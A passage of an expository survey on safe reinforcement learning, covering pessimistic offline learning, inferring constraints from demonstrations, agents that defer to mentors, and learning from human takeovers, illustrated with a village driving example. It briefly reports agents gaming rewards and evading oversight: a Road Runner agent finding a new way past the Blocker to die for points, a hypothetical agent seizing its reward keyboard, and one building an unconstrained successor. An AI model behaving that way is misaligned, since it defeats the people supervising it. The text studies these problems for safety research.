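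Two further details limit what the hopper result shows. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by running candidate policies in the simulator and comparing their true scores, which requires knowing the true reward and being able to run trials. The result also depends on the algorithm. CQL, another popular offline method, scored 79.7 on the hopper's medium-replay data with the true reward and 1.9 with the zero reward.

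Li and colleagues' most important claim about disasters is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. The people who collected the data need not have behaved safely, because engineers can delete the unsafe parts afterwards. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated driving and pushing tasks with hazards. They deleted every step that incurred a safety cost and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of them, ATAC, kept its cost within the benchmark's limit on nine of the 16 datasets, while the best specialized safety algorithm for each task did so on seven. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit.

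The limit in that comparison is a total cost of 34.29, so a "safe" agent can still run into hazards. Such a limit is reasonable for bumps and scrapes but wrong for the ravine. The theorem doesn't supply a better standard, because the agent's probability of leaving the data shrinks toward zero only as the data and the pessimism grow. The condition that a safe policy can stay inside the data is also restrictive, because a gust of wind can push the car off the recorded path. Imitators also drift off it, a problem that later research on driving addresses with recovery examples.

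### Inferring prohibitions from safe demonstrations

Pessimism keeps a machine close to the data regardless of why the demonstrators went no further. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the rules that the demonstrators were following, so that the machine can leave the data where those rules allow it. It usually starts from a known reward, such as one based on travel time, and looks for an unknown constraint that explains why the demonstrators gave up some of that reward.

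Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that if a demonstrator always does the best the rules allow, any alternative that would have earned more must break a rule. Otherwise she could have taken the alternative, continued as well as the rules permit, and earned more than she did, which contradicts the assumption that she did her best. The comparison has to include what she could still earn afterwards, because a shortcut that saves a minute but leaves her stranded isn't better.

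In the village, the mountain road is 10 units faster and the drivers never take it, so the machine infers that taking it breaks a rule. The machine never has to estimate the loss from a fall, but it treats the drivers' refusal to take the road for 10 units as a refusal to take it for any gain. It would rule out the road even for the doctor who took it to reach a dying patient, with 5,000 units at stake. The inference also relies heavily on the assumption that the demonstrators do their best. If they haven't heard about a safe new bridge that shortens the trip, the machine would infer that the bridge is forbidden too.

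Researchers disagree about what to conclude about states that no demonstration reaches and that would not have yielded more reward. Scobee and Sastry's 2019 method adds as few prohibitions as it needs to make the demonstrations likely. Lindner and colleagues' method, from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), instead permits only behavior that the demonstrations prove safe.

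A third road shows the difference. Suppose the long road takes 60 units, the mountain road 50 and a forest track 75. The log contains 1,000 trips, all on the long road. Scobee and Sastry's method uses the exponential rule from earlier sections to model drivers who usually, but not always, choose faster routes. With β at 1 and no prohibitions, such a driver would take the long road about once in 22,000 trips, so 1,000 long-road trips in a row would be practically impossible. Once the method forbids the mountain road, the probability of the log rises to 0.9997. Forbidding the forest track as well would raise it only to 1, which is too small an improvement to justify another rule. The method leaves the forest track open because its slowness already explains why nobody uses it.

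Lindner and colleagues describe each policy by its feature averages, which measure how much it does of each relevant thing on average. They assume that every safety cost is a weighted sum of these features and that a policy's average cost must stay under a limit. If two policies meet the limit, any mixture of them does too, because the mixture's cost lies between theirs. The safe set is therefore the convex hull of the demonstrated averages, which contains every mixture of them. They prove that this is the largest set that guarantees safety without further assumptions, because for any point outside it, some possible limit would allow every demonstration but rule out that point.

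If the features are the shares of trips on each road, the only demonstrated point is 100 percent on the long road. Any use of the forest track lies outside the convex hull, so that method rules it out. Both methods prohibit the mountain road, but the smallest set of prohibitions allows the forest track. We can't tell from the log which method is right about the track, because the drivers would avoid it whether it is perfectly safe or crosses a rotten bridge. Allowing the track risks sending a car onto the bridge, while prohibiting it risks wasting a good road.

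The hull's guarantee depends on the choice of features. If the features had recorded only minutes spent beside a drop and minutes spent on ice, the forest track would score zero on both, just like the long road. It would then lie inside the hull, and the method would accept it despite the rotten bridge. The features have to include whatever makes a place dangerous, and careful demonstrations can't show which feature is missing.

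Researchers have recently tried to get closer to the true boundary without collecting unsafe data. Zhang and colleagues train a model of the dynamics on the demonstrations, use it to predict the results of slight variations on the demonstrator's actions, and label as unsafe the variations that would have earned more reward. They tested the method in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, scoring the overlap between the inferred forbidden region and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.707, while a leading rival, ICSDICE, averaged 0.425 even though it had extra data from policies that might have broken the rules.

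The inferred rules were still imperfect. A planner that used them spent 4 to 9 percent of time steps inside the forbidden region, depending on the maze. The planner itself caused some of these violations, since it also clipped corners in three of the four mazes when given the true obstacles. In five tasks with more complex simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues' method cut violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with ICSDICE. They also note that the method needs a known reward and that its labels depend on how accurate the model is away from the demonstrations. The model may be accurate enough for small variations, but one trained only on safe driving in the middle of the road has no data about what happens at the edge of a ravine.

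Other recent methods don't draw a boundary. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy without estimating the hidden costs. The policy learns to visit states and take actions about as often as the safe demonstrator did, while otherwise varying its behavior as much as possible. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) rate each action by a mixture of its expected reward and an estimate of how safe the state is, so that their algorithm can balance caution against high-reward behavior that may include unsafe steps. That balance requires deciding how much reward justifies a given loss of safety, which comes close to assigning a value to the danger.

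### When the roads or the rules change

The case for staying inside the data is strongest while conditions match those in which the data was recorded. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a learner would need to know to go further. They study demonstrators who maximize an unknown reward under known safety constraints, and describe every reward function that fits the behavior.

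As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include those produced by potential shaping and those that assign a lower value to anything the demonstrator never visits. Safety limits enlarge this set. If a limit is binding, meaning that the demonstrator goes right up to it, a learner can add any positive multiple of that limit's cost to the reward and still fit the demonstrations. The limit stops the demonstrator from going further, so her behavior doesn't show how much further she would go.

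One of their examples has two actions and can be applied to the village. Suppose a river road is worth 2 units more than the long road, but a rule allows drivers to use it for at most three quarters of their trips. Without the rule, slightly random drivers with β = 1 would use it for 88 percent of trips, so under the rule they use it for exactly 75 percent. An observer who ignores the rule infers an advantage of about 1.1 units, while one who knows the rule can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1. If the village lifts the rule, the first observer's machine will stay at 75 percent, and the second observer cannot say what to do.

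Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this problem is general. When demonstrators never rule out any action entirely, the observations must determine the true reward up to an added constant for every reward function that fits them to carry over to slightly different dynamics and arbitrary safety limits. Cao and colleagues met this standard by observing random demonstrators in two environments. A designer can also meet it by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features that passes a computable test, provided that no combination of the features could be mistaken for potential shaping or a safety cost. In practice, though, careful drivers would still take far too long to reveal the weight on a fall.

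Snow on the long road is such a change in the dynamics. The machine's one familiar action no longer leads to the town, and pessimism gives the same lowest value to taking the mountain road, taking the forest track and staying in the garage. Staying in the garage gets this value because the log contains no canceled trips. Unless somebody has marked staying there as safe, the machine has no more reason to do so than to drive up the mountain.

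## Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

When snow closes the long road, the machine could ask a villager who knows the hills. The villager can tell it to stay at home or take the forest track without assigning a value to a fall. Several researchers have designed agents that ask for help like this. The agents assume the worst about whatever their experience doesn't cover, and let a mentor choose when the worst case looks bad enough.

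### Why a learner cannot manage alone

Suppose the snow leaves the machine with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which either the mountain road or the forest track is deadly, the other is safe, and the machine can't tell which from its log. If it must choose one, any rule it follows takes the mountain road with some probability q. The machine then crashes with probability q if the mountain road is deadly, and 1 − q if the forest track is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so every such rule fails at least half the time in one of the two cases. A wrecked machine gets no further reward, so the expected loss keeps growing with time, and later learning can't reduce it. Refusing both roads avoids the wreck but gives up the safe road forever, so the loss still grows with time.

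Offline pessimism can't break the tie either. Plaut and colleagues review two approaches besides assuming that every error can be repaired. Some researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact list of actions that cause a catastrophe, or a fully safe policy together with regular resets to the starting point. The drivers' log amounts to a safe policy only while the long road is open. A few researchers instead let the agent ask for help.

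Assuming the worst without a mentor can also leave an agent stuck with a worse option. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on two options whose chances of paying out may change from round to round, possibly because of an adversary. The worst-case agent always takes the option with the better guaranteed minimum. Its worst-case regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best choice, is lower than a standard Bayesian agent's. But it never switches, even if the other option keeps paying more. This is correct if an adversary is setting a trap, but the agent loses reward if the other option is simply better.

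### The worst of the plausible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a milder worst-case rule with a mentor. The agent has a list of world models. Each one gives the probability of every next observation and reward, given the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a weight on each model. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

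To choose an action, the agent adds models to a set in order of weight, highest first, until the set covers more than a fraction β of its belief. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected long-run reward under any model in the set. It then follows the policy for which this reward is highest.

Suppose the machine's models for a snowy day have these weights: 70 percent for "both roads are safe", 20 percent for "the bridge on the forest track is rotten", 8 percent for "the gravel on the mountain road gives way", and 2 percent for both dangers together. With β at 0.85, the set contains only the first two models. The mountain road is safe in both, so the machine takes it. With β at 0.95, the set also includes the model with the loose gravel. Each road now leads to zero reward forever in one of the models, so both have a worst case of 0.

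When every option has a worst case of 0, the agent defers to the mentor, who picks the action. It also defers at random, more often when the mentor seems to know something useful. To decide, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behavior from its current beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.5, the chance of deferring is 20 percent.

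Every model in the set counts fully and the rest are ignored, so the agent doesn't need to know exactly how likely the gravel is to give way. It also doesn't need the log to show how bad the ravine is. A fall may be a brief delay in one model and the end of all reward in another, and if both models fit the log and are in the set, the agent acts on the second. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example in which people rate an agent by typing numbers at a keyboard. In one model the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another it is how satisfied the people are. A pessimistic agent has little reason to seize the keyboard, because doing so would presumably earn little under the second model.

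### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a car setting out for the ravine's edge. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E approaches 0. The designers don't have to define E, and nobody has to be able to recognize it when it happens.

The proof uses a second world model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the second model stays in the agent's set of models. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or defers to the mentor.

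The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's starting weight and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of it. Suppose w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand. To keep the risk below 1 percent, 1 − β must be no more than 10⁻¹¹, which is extremely pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because the true model gains weight as data come in. If w rose to one half, 1 − β could be as large as five in a million. Ordinary careful driving is useful even though it contains no disasters, because it eliminates models that are wrong about ordinary driving.

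The theorem assumes that the true world is on the agent's list. The list must also contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by considering only events that a computer can check for with little enough computation. The right β also depends on the event, since a twin for a complicated event may start with a much smaller weight. The theorem limits only what the agent does. The guarantee still holds if the mentor drives into the ravine, so it is valuable only if people trust the mentor not to do that.

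Despite this caution, with probability 1 the agent's long-run performance is at least as good as the mentor's, and its chance of deferring goes to 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth one half, and the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time, while a pure imitator would keep flipping the coin. However, these results describe the limit and don't show how long the agent needs.

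### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify this design and prove how fast it learns. Their agent maximizes its ordinary expected reward over all its world models, with no worst-case rule. It is cautious because it believes that a reward of −L is possible, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. L is a large number that the designer sets, not an estimate of the loss from a fall. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain from trying something new, and it thinks it has a great deal to lose.

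A mentor takes over for any step at which the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to a future in which every reward is −L. Its predicted value is then at most 1 − q(L + 1), because the value of any other future is at most 1. The mentor therefore takes over whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). This threshold is 1 in 500 when L is 999 and 1 in 500,000 when L is 999,999.

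In familiar situations q becomes very small, because the agent has seen many of them without ever getting a negative reward. When something happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out the models in which that event makes the reward −L from then on, so q jumps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these safety handovers to the mentor is finite, however long the agent runs.

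The agent also needs to learn from its mentors, so at step t it hands control to a mentor at random with probability t^(−1/3), for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. Mentors' involvement fades slowly. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, mentors still make about 70 percent of the decisions around the millionth step, and about 4 percent around the trillionth.

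In return, the agent learns to match the best of its mentors. The number of its first T steps on which it does noticeably worse grows more slowly than T raised to any power above two thirds, so the share of such steps goes to 0. Caution weakens this guarantee, because the bound grows with the square of L. When L is 1,000, one term alone makes the bound guarantee nothing for the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, but no one has yet tested this.

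The safety result is that the agent will not be the first to do anything that is simple to describe. An event's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize it. If L is at least 2 to the power of this length plus a constant, the agent never causes the event until a mentor has. Each extra bit doubles the L required, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger. The required L doesn't depend on how harmful the event is, so a scratched door and a fatal fall need the same L if they take equally long to describe.

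Ebtekar and Cohen's protection can also continue after an event first happens. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the agent cannot cause that event until it has already happened 36 times, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only the first time. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound also doesn't depend on how complicated the true world is, while Cohen and Hutter's depends on it through the weight w.

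However, an agent that avoids everything new also avoids good things that are new. If the village builds a safe bridge, the agent won't cross it until a mentor has. If L is large enough, the agent will even defer to the mentor at moments that are special only because they are easy to describe, such as step 2²⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that they are safe.

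### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Both agents update their beliefs over an enormous list of possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids this by having the agent judge how similar its present situation is to the ones it has already asked about.

In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of getting through the whole run. A 0.9999 chance of safety at each step leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to 0, but here the total loss relative to a mentor facing the same situations must go to 0.

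The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a crash happened, not how likely it was. It sees only what the mentor does when it asks. Its behavior therefore doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the guarantees hold simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions. A designer can use the algorithm without knowing how dangerous each action is.

The main assumption is local generalization, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant k and any two situations x and x′,

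|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ k × (distance between x and x′).

For example, Plaut and colleagues note in their later work that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are otherwise alike. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, an encoding that records only size breaks the assumption, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

The 2024 paper proves that, even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor, any agent whose questions become rare will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, with k equal to 1 and situations spread evenly along a line of length 1. The line is divided into 30,000 equal sections, and in each one a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe. An answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others,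 and it never asks a question in at least 29,000 of them. There it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Local generalization limits the danger in such narrow sections, so each wrong guess adds at most 1 in 60,000 to the chance of catastrophe. But the agent makes almost half a million wrong guesses, which brings its overall chance of catastrophe to about 98 percent.

To rule out mentors whose behavior has no pattern to learn, Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes do little harm. Their algorithm has two parts. One limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weighted collection of candidate policies, occasionally asking the mentor at random, and lowering the weight of candidates that got the answer wrong. The other limits how dangerous any one mistake can be. It compares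 the present situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action that the agent is about to take, and asks the mentor if none is close enough. Together they make both the rate of questions and the total extra chance of catastrophe go to 0 as the run gets longer.

A simple family of policies isn't enough without local generalization either. Suppose the mentor brakes only in one narrow range of situations, and a single failure to brake there is fatal. This policy is very simple, but an agent that rarely asks the mentor will probably never ask in that range, and will almost certainly drive through without braking.

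A car that never leaves the garage is safe but useless, so Plaut and colleagues extend the result to environments with irreversible changes where the agent also has to earn reward. They compare the agent's whole run with a run by the mentor from the same start, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven loses about one unit of reward at every later step. Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

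The extension needs no new algorithm. Because the original guarantee covers every payoff function at once, Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. An agent that does well on all of these must visit nearly the same states as the mentor. If it also takes nearly the same actions there, it earns nearly the same reward. Over T steps, its total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times its total regret in avoiding catastrophe. That regret shrinks as T grows, so the loss of reward per step goes to 0.

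### How quickly the questions become rare

In the extended result, the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The loss of reward grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. With one dimension the exponent is 3/4, and it approaches 1 as n increases. The table illustrates this, ignoring constant factors.

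| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps until the share falls to one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent has to ask about situations close to all those it may meet, and the number needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension n. The constant factors make the bound worse, since one of them is the largest distance between observed situations raised to the power n. A car working from raw camera images would need far more than 100 dimensions, so by this bound it would ask for help on practically every trip for as long as anyone drove it.

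These are upper bounds, so a real agent might need fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting from an existing dataset so that the agent doesn't have to learn everything by asking. The agent could then learn about the long road from the village log and save its questions for the snow.

### What the mentor has to supply

These agents don't need anyone to tell them how bad a disaster is, but they all need a mentor who knows a safe action. The villagers may not know one, because they have never driven the mountain road in snow, and a mentor who guesses is in no better position than the machine. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists it may be better to avoid the application.

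Even a good mentor may struggle if the handover comes late. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the situation that earlier policies created. For example, a villager who would never drive up an icy road may not know what to do when the machine hands over control halfway up. They also point out that an agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

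*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting, since mentors cost money and aren't always available. The agent begins with a policy that works well in familiar situations but may behave unpredictably elsewhere. It can learn when to abstain if its inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from familiar situations, however, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can make its average loss go to 0. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it is for a car in the garage but often isn't for a car on a bend.

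The mentor tells the agent what to do each time it asks, but not how bad the loss would be. A villager who says "stay home" has weighed the danger of the ravine against 10 units of time, but the agent receives only the action. When a doctor needs to take the same road to reach a dying patient, the agent has to ask again, unless its description of the situation includes the patient.

### Dangers that the agent doesn't notice

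Cohen and Hutter's theorem protects against events that have never happened, but some dangers have precedents. Suppose a mentor once takes the mountain road to fetch a midwife. The theorem no longer stops the agent from taking that road, because "a car takes the mountain road" now has a precedent. If the road later becomes well known, all the plausible models may agree that it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall. The agent is pessimistic about which model is true, but within each model it still averages over outcomes. Suppose its future is worth 0.800 if it takes the long road, 0.802 if it arrives safely by the mountain road, and 0 if it falls. The mountain road is then worth 0.999 × 0.802, or about 0.801, so the agent takes it. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the designer's rewards reflect how bad a fall is compared with the time saved. Pessimism removes the need to know how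 bad a fall is only while the agent is unsure how likely a fall is.

Local generalization has a similar weakness, since it counts a situation as familiar if it is close to one the mentor has handled. A wet road at 1 °C looks much like an icy one at −1 °C, so an agent that measures distance by temperature and appearance may use the answer for the wet road on the icy one. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs only the distance to the nearest situation it has asked about, not a full description of what makes situations alike. But that distance must be exactly right, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

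The belief-based agents don't need a measure of distance, but nobody can run them as defined. Cohen and Hutter's agent has to update an infinite list of models and plan through every possible future, and they present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. The Golden Handcuffs agent isn't computable even in principle. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm is simpler, but its collection of candidate policies can be huge. It may contain about 10⁵⁶ policies for a million steps, one dimension and a policy family with a complexity (VC dimension) of 10.

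A practical version of any of these agents would therefore recognize new situations only approximately. If it mistakes an icy bend for a familiar wet one, it doesn't ask for help, and a mentor who acts only when asked has no chance to object.

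## Learning from human interventions

A human supervisor can step in without waiting for the machine to request help. Engineers have long tested self-driving cars this way, with a supervisor who sits in the car and takes the wheel when she dislikes where it is heading.

A human supervisor's interventions are valuable because they provide data from states that careful demonstrators never visit. When a half-trained car drifts toward a cliff edge, the supervisor's takeover marks the point where the drift became unacceptable. The data then include the limit of acceptable driving, although no car has fallen. The supervisor also needs less skill than a demonstrator. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

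### What a takeover shows

When a supervisor takes the wheel, a learner can infer that she expected something bad to happen if the machine carried on, and roughly when she began to expect it. If she steers rather than just pressing a stop button, the learner also gets an example of what to do instead.

The timing of a takeover is imprecise because people need time to react. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* how an earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, allows for this delay. It counts driving as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the supervisor lets go, and all other driving as good.

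Some methods copy the corrections, such as *TakeAD* (2025), which trains a driving policy to imitate an expert's takeovers and then to prefer the expert's driving to its own. RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues, learns from when the takeovers happen instead. It gives a reward of −1 to the action just before a takeover and 0 to every other action, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that avoids takeovers. In their example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A machine that learns to avoid takeovers would stay out of such situations, rather than learn to slam on the brakes as she did. On a set of simulated control tasks, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, and its lead grew when the supervisor's corrections were poor.

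RLIF's only reward is −1 for each intervention, which doesn't measure how bad the avoided outcome was. Replacing it with −1,000,000 would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Every intervention also counts the same, whether the supervisor was preventing a scratch or saving the passengers' lives. A route where she takes the wheel twice to avoid denting the bumper therefore scores worse than one where she takes it once to avoid driving into a ravine. This may do little harm while she is in the car, but the policy will still favor the ravine route after she leaves.

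In principle, the moment a supervisor takes over a car near a drop depends on L, the size of the loss if it falls. Let c be the effort and delay of taking over, and let p be the chance of a fall if she waits a little longer. If she cares about average outcomes, she takes over once p × L exceeds c, so a larger L makes her act earlier. But p climbs steeply near a drop. If it rises tenfold with every 10 centimeters, a loss a thousand times larger makes her act only 30 centimeters sooner. A car drifting sideways at half a meter per second covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, and a moment's distraction could delay her by as much. From such data, a learner can recover only an ordering, in which carrying on was worse than taking over close to the edge but not farther away.

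### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Two papers from 2017 set out the basic scheme. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* by Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describes a small grid with pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into one, the supervisor blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a reward of −200 or less, as if it had fallen in.

Abel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a supervisor with imperfect knowledge. If her estimate of every action's long-run value is within β of the truth, she can block bad actions without ever blocking the best one, and the agent never does more than 4β worse than the best it could do. For the ravine, her estimates depend on the missing number, the loss from a fall. If she puts that loss at 20,000 units when it is really 30,000, her value for driving off the edge is wrong by 10,000. The guarantee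 then allows a shortfall of up to 40,000 units, which is more than the loss from a fall.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human supervisor watch a new agent play a slowed-down Atari game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, she replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate her decisions and took over from her permanently. This method didn't require estimates of the value of catastrophic states, because the supervisor only had to say which actions were unacceptable under any circumstances.

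Two of the researchers acted as supervisors, for about four and a half hours per game. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker supervised them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000.

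Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but could go through with the action once human supervision ended. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could win in a game. In Pong, this happened because the network, as it went on learning, forgot what it had learned about a danger it now rarely met. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A large penalty was therefore not enough to prevent catastrophes. It was not necessary either, because in Space Invaders the Blocker stopped the action even though the algorithm capped every reward and penalty at 1, so the penalty could not outweigh what the agent stood to win.

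The Blocker works only if it recognizes the danger, and in Road Runner an early version did not. An agent in that game can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats an easy part of the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent, presumably because the Blocker had learned from few scenes like that one. The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

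All three catastrophes were "locally avoidable", meaning that a change of course just before the event prevents it. The supervisor then only has to recognize that a catastrophe is imminent. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. On the mountain road, a driver who drifts onto the shoulder can steer back, but one who enters an icy bend too fast may be unable to avoid a crash.

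The human time needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. Starting with an agent that careful would have raised the time to 110 days. As with the village drivers, the better the agent behaves, the fewer examples it gives of the actions that need blocking. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them.

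Researchers are still trying to automate the supervisor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside a robot's policy to decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A human remains as a safety backstop.

### The lander that never lands

A machine that learns only to avoid takeovers may learn useless behavior. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lunar lander with a supervisor who stops it for descending too fast near the ground. A lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor never stopped it, but it also never landed.

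They explain this with visit frequencies, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The rate of interventions is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the lowest rate have frequencies that fill one face of the polytope, or a single corner.

Suppose the village machine chooses each day between the long road, the mountain road, the forest track and the garage. Its policies are the mixtures of these four choices, which form a tetrahedron with one choice at each corner. If the supervisor stops it only on the mountain road, the policies that avoid being stopped form the triangle between the other three corners, which includes staying in the garage forever. If she stops it whenever it doesn't take the long road, the only policy left is to take the long road every day.

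Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor's interventions are by how much the true reward can differ between two policies on this face. A supervisor who steps in only to prevent disasters scores badly, because her interventions rule out the ravine but give no reason to head for the town.

Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a prior policy, which might come from behavior cloning. It penalizes takeovers heavily and departures from the prior slightly. In the limit, the learner avoids takeovers completely and otherwise stays as close to the prior as it can. Suppose the cloned policy takes the long road on 60 percent of days, the mountain road on 30, the forest track on 8 and the garage on 2. If takeovers rule out the mountain road, RIFT keeps the other three in their original proportions, which gives them 86, 11 and 3 percent. RLIF has no prior, and its algorithm favors varied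 behavior, so it would choose each of the three equally often.

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods with simulated supervisors, which stopped the lander when its action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. They also made the supervisors slow or unreliable. The table shows how often the trained lander succeeded on its own.

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
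| Acts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Acts 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| Acts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps on which it should act | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

RIFT works well even when interventions are late or missed, as they sometimes are with human supervisors. But a missed intervention in the lander simulation only loses some information, while on the mountain road it could wreck the car. RIFT also depends on its prior. When Pronovost and colleagues built a prior that contained only the information in the intervention signal, its success rate was nearly 50 percent, and RIFT hardly changed it. RIFT also doesn't learn about dangers that never make the supervisor intervene. When the supervisor stopped the lander only for its sideways movement, the remaining failures were crashes into the ground.

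### What people do when they supervise

Simulated supervisors usually intervene when the machine's current action is bad enough. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do the same, using eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, such as picking up a can. They trained a reference policy for each task and used it to rate every action. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but before takeovers the robot had made little or no progress over the preceding steps.

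The corrections were also mediocre. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of cases, and 30.1 percent of the takeovers left the robot farther from its goal. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as hints about what to try. Their method adds a small bonus to the human's actions during training but keeps that bonus out of the values of the states that led to the takeover. When four people supervised robots trained with six methods, theirs succeeded most often, while RLIF failed to learn in the time available.

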